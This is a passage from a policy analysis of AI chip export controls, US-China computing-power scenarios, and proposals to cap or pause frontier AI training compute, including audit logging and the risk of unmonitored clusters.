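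Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) in May confirmed that exporters need a license for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate their data centers.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power closed a large gap. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, since 2009, the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export. Data centers that already exceeded the new limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Framework.

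### How a fixed performance limit ages

An H100 scores about 15,800, so the January limit is a third above it. Nvidia's B300 has 2.5 times the H100's rate, or 1.9 times the limit. If the performance of the best chips keeps rising 62% a year, the rate in Nvidia's long record, the gap widens:

| Yearly growth in performance per chip | Best chip compared with the limit in 2029 |
|---|---|
| 62% | 8.0 times |
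| 20% | 3.3 times |
| None | 1.9 times |

The limit does more to preserve an American lead when chips improve quickly. With fast growth, a Chinese company in 2029 would need eight legal chips to match one of the best American ones, plus the power and networking to run them, whereas with no growth it would still need only two.

A fixed limit works less well if the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 1,000 legal chips can do in 2029 what 27,000 can do today. When chips improve quickly, a fixed limit also covers more ordinary products. If scores rise 62% a year, the successors to a graphics card that scores 5,000 today would score above 21,000 in three years.

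The effect of the 50% condition changes differently over time, because it is based on American purchases of the same product. The quota for China grows as long as American companies keep buying the H200, so it stops growing when they switch to better chips and keeps growing if progress stalls. Chip makers can't get around this by designing a new model just below the limit, because the rule covers only chips that were on sale in the United States in January 2026.

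The supply conditions make the rule behave very differently across the four scenarios:

| Scenario | Can exporters meet the supply conditions? | Where the pressure on the controls comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Only if supply catches up with American orders | Demand for chips above the limit |
| Long shortage | Hardly ever, if they certify honestly | Smuggling, which pays more when chips are scarce |
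| Investment fall | Easily, because factories have spare capacity | Manufacturers that need new customers |
| Sudden loss | No, because there are hardly any new chips | Used chips and rented computing power |

So the rule would allow the most exports if investment fell, just when American companies had cut their own purchases. To preserve a lead in computing power, the government would need to limit the total computing power exported each year, measured in H100-equivalents, and plan to lower that limit when American purchases fall.

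### Whether exports cost American buyers chips

The strongest recent case against selling chips to China is *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The paper argues that every chip sent to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies, because older chips need the same scarce manufacturing capacity as new ones. Its best evidence is that in March Nvidia reportedly moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, after uncertainty about the rules held up H200 sales to China. Vera Rubin already had orders from OpenAI and Google. CNAS doubts that any exporter could credibly certify that sales to China don't reduce American supply.

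How much compute other buyers lose when H200s are sold to China depends on which input is scarce. An H200 has 141 GB of high-bandwidth memory, and a B300 uses about 115 GB per H100-equivalent. If memory limits output, each exported H200 gives China one H100-equivalent and takes about 1.2 from other buyers. Selling China 500,000 H200s would displace about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of world shipments in 2026. If 3 nm wafers were the only limit, the loss would be smaller, since TSMC makes the H200 on an older process and would have to convert those tools before using them for 3 nm wafers.

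CNAS is therefore right about the direction of the effect while the shortage lasts, but 2% of supply would not change the American side of the race much. In the sudden-loss scenario, the same 500,000 chips would be a sixth of a year's world shipments. In the investment-fall scenario, factories could make them without reducing supply to American customers, so the argument from scarcity would no longer apply.

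Supporters of limited sales argue that Chinese companies will stay dependent on American hardware if they can buy it, and that China's own chip industry will grow more slowly without their orders. The revenue would also help pay for American research, which would matter most in a slump. CNAS replies that the Chinese government is spending billions on domestic chips regardless, and that buying chips does not tie a customer to the supplier for long. Neither side has much direct evidence. The case for selling is weakest in a shortage, when Nvidia can sell everything it makes elsewhere, and strongest when investment falls.

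CNAS does not want to restrict sales to allies. American companies build many of their data centers abroad, so such limits could make electricity and buildings the bottleneck again. CNAS recommends selling high-bandwidth memory only to approved chip designers, which should be practical because only a handful of companies buy it separately. That control would still work after a sudden loss of chip supply, since most of the memory comes from South Korea.

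### Who loses most if Taiwan's factories stop

A halt in Taiwan's chip production would do the most damage to the countries whose companies buy most of its AI chips, above all the United States. Huawei's chips come from SMIC's factories in mainland China, so its production could continue, but from a low level. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the company's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

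Suppose Chinese companies have 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. Suppose also that they receive 5% of shipments in the steady-growth scenario and half of the few chips shipped in the sudden-loss scenario.

| End of 2028 | Chinese companies | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 0.60 | 9.8 | 16 to 1 |
| Sudden loss | 0.27 | 1.6 | 6 to 1 |

The halt leaves Chinese companies with 56% less computing power than under steady growth, and everyone else with 84% less. Chinese companies lose computing power too because they also use Nvidia chips that TSMC makes. The American side would keep a large lead for years, since Chinese factories would have to ship about 14 times as much as assumed here to catch up by the end of 2028.

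In that scenario, export controls would have few new chips to restrict. The rule on rented computing power and checks on where used chips go would matter much more.

### Proposals to cap compute

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set number of FLOP. Governments would enforce the limit with hardware that blocks larger runs, a chip register and chip production quotas. An expert panel would lower the limit when a model matched the performance of earlier ones with less compute.

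The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the American government. The research group suggests moving from the simplest to the most demanding, and choosing only one of the middle two:

- Pause work on stronger models for a time, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.
- Require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
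- Let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Limit the risk a company may create, as estimated by independent assessors with access to its systems.

The nine-month rule doesn't require a chip forecast. It delays developers a lot when models are improving quickly and only a little when a shortage has already slowed progress. The risk limit doesn't depend on chip supply either, but it requires assessors who can estimate the risk credibly. The allocation minimums are the most sensitive to supply.

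Auditors would need records to enforce caps on compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce them. The company would log the chip type, hours used and purpose of every job, and convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and staff would then separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. Any job that did both would count as capability work.

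The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of its error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other" category. An outside auditor would check the report. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that now uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for customers, and leaves 7% idle, would have to move most of its research compute to other uses. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percentage points. That would be accurate enough to enforce a 20% cap but not a 5% cap, because a company reporting 5% could be using twice as much.

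### Shares and absolute amounts

A cap can limit research to a share of a developer's compute or to a fixed amount. Take a developer with 100 units of compute at the end of 2026 that uses 60% of it for research, as Anthropic did in 2025. If it keeps the same share of the world's chips, its research compute at the end of 2029 would be:

| Rule from January 2027 | Steady growth | Long shortage | Investment fall | Sudden loss |
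|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 938 | 317 | 123 | 103 |
| At most 20% of its compute | 313 | 106 | 41 | 34 |
| At most 5% of its compute | 78 | 26 | 10 | 9 |
| At most 60 units | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A cap set as a share restricts research least when progress is fastest. Under steady growth, the 20% cap cuts research sharply at first, but research compute returns to its old level of 60 units after about 14 months and reaches five times that level by the end of 2029. Even the 5% cap lets it return to 60 units by about September 2029. In the sudden loss, the 20% cap leaves barely half of the old amount after a shortage has already slowed research.

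The 5% cap on research also gives developers a reason to buy more chips. A developer that wants one more chip for research has to add 20 to its fleet, which would make a shortage worse. A startup without customers could do almost no research, so the government would have to exempt small companies.

A fixed amount has the same effect on research compute in every scenario and doesn't reward hoarding. But a large company might split itself up to get several allowances, and better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same 60 units. The AI Futures Project would adjust its minimums according to measured capabilities, which deals with the second problem for either kind of cap. A fixed amount with such adjustments looks better than a fixed share. Dean and Larsen's disclosure could support it if companies also published the total, which they would already have in their logs.

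A cap that binds only American developers has limited time to work. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A sudden loss of chip supply would shrink the American lead in chips, so the government might have less time.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

A common objection to pauses is that chips accumulate while developers can't train on them, so progress jumps when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project calls this compute "dry tinder" and considers it mainly a problem for long international agreements.

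Suppose a pause lasts from January 2027 to the end of 2029 and does not change shipments. Whitfill and colleagues found that doubling training compute raises the time horizon of an AI agent by about 37%. Applying this to the growth in the stock gives a rough idea of the jump:

| Scenario | H100-equivalents added during the pause | Growth of the stock | Jump in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 730 million | 15.6 times | 3.4 times |
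| Long shortage | 210 million | 5.3 times | 2.1 times |
| Investment fall | 50 million | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Sudden loss | 36 million | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

The objection is serious under steady growth, where developers would make up about a year's progress, at the 2019–2025 rate, within a single training run. In the sudden-loss scenario, they would make up only two or three months' worth. Even the larger jump would leave AI well behind where three uninterrupted years would have taken it, so the pause would still have gained time. The danger is that safety researchers and governments would have only a few months to deal with a year's worth of change.

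These figures assume that algorithms don't improve, which is roughly what would happen if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers. If the pause covered only large training runs and research continued, algorithms might become 27 times as efficient. Effective compute could then jump about 420-fold under steady growth, far more than it would from better and more numerous chips alone.

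The stock of chips would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because companies that can't train new models have less reason to buy chips. Governments could also limit production, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. If shipments stayed at the 2026 level, the stock would grow only 2.8-fold in three years. But customers would then not have enough computing power for the whole pause, and chip makers would have less money for research.

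Ending the pause gradually would be less disruptive. A government could raise the limit on training runs 2.5-fold every six months, which would spread a 15.6-fold increase over 18 months. This works only if governments choose to end the pause. If an agreement collapses, developers can use all their available compute at once. For that case, the AI Futures Project has suggested "mutually assured compute destruction" between the countries involved.

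Some of the jump in research compute needs no new chips. If a developer went from using 5% of its compute for research back to 60%, it would have 12 times as much research compute the next day in any of the four scenarios. Anyone designing a cap should therefore plan how to lift it, even if chip shipments have stopped.

### Small clusters outside the rules

Caps are easiest to enforce in large data centers. They depend on nobody being able to train a dangerous model on the chips that inspectors miss, which becomes less likely as training gets more efficient. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models shows how much developers can already do below 10²⁶ FLOP.

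If 1% of the stock at the end of 2026, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, escapes monitoring, those chips could support about 15 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, at 32,000 H100s each. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for the same result threefold each year, each run would need only about 1,200 H100s after three years, and the unmonitored chips could support over 400 runs. In the sudden-loss scenario, algorithmic progress is slower, so each run would still need about 4,500 H100s and the chips could support about 110.

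Putting the chips in separate buildings may not prevent this. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but a rule that depended on finding large buildings or fast connections between chips would become less reliable as these methods improved.

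Small groups can use an efficient method only after someone has discovered it, and discovery usually takes many experiments on large clusters. Unlike a cap on the largest training runs, a cap on research compute would therefore slow the decline in the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. It would not reverse the past decline, so inspectors would still have to look for smaller clusters as efficient methods spread.
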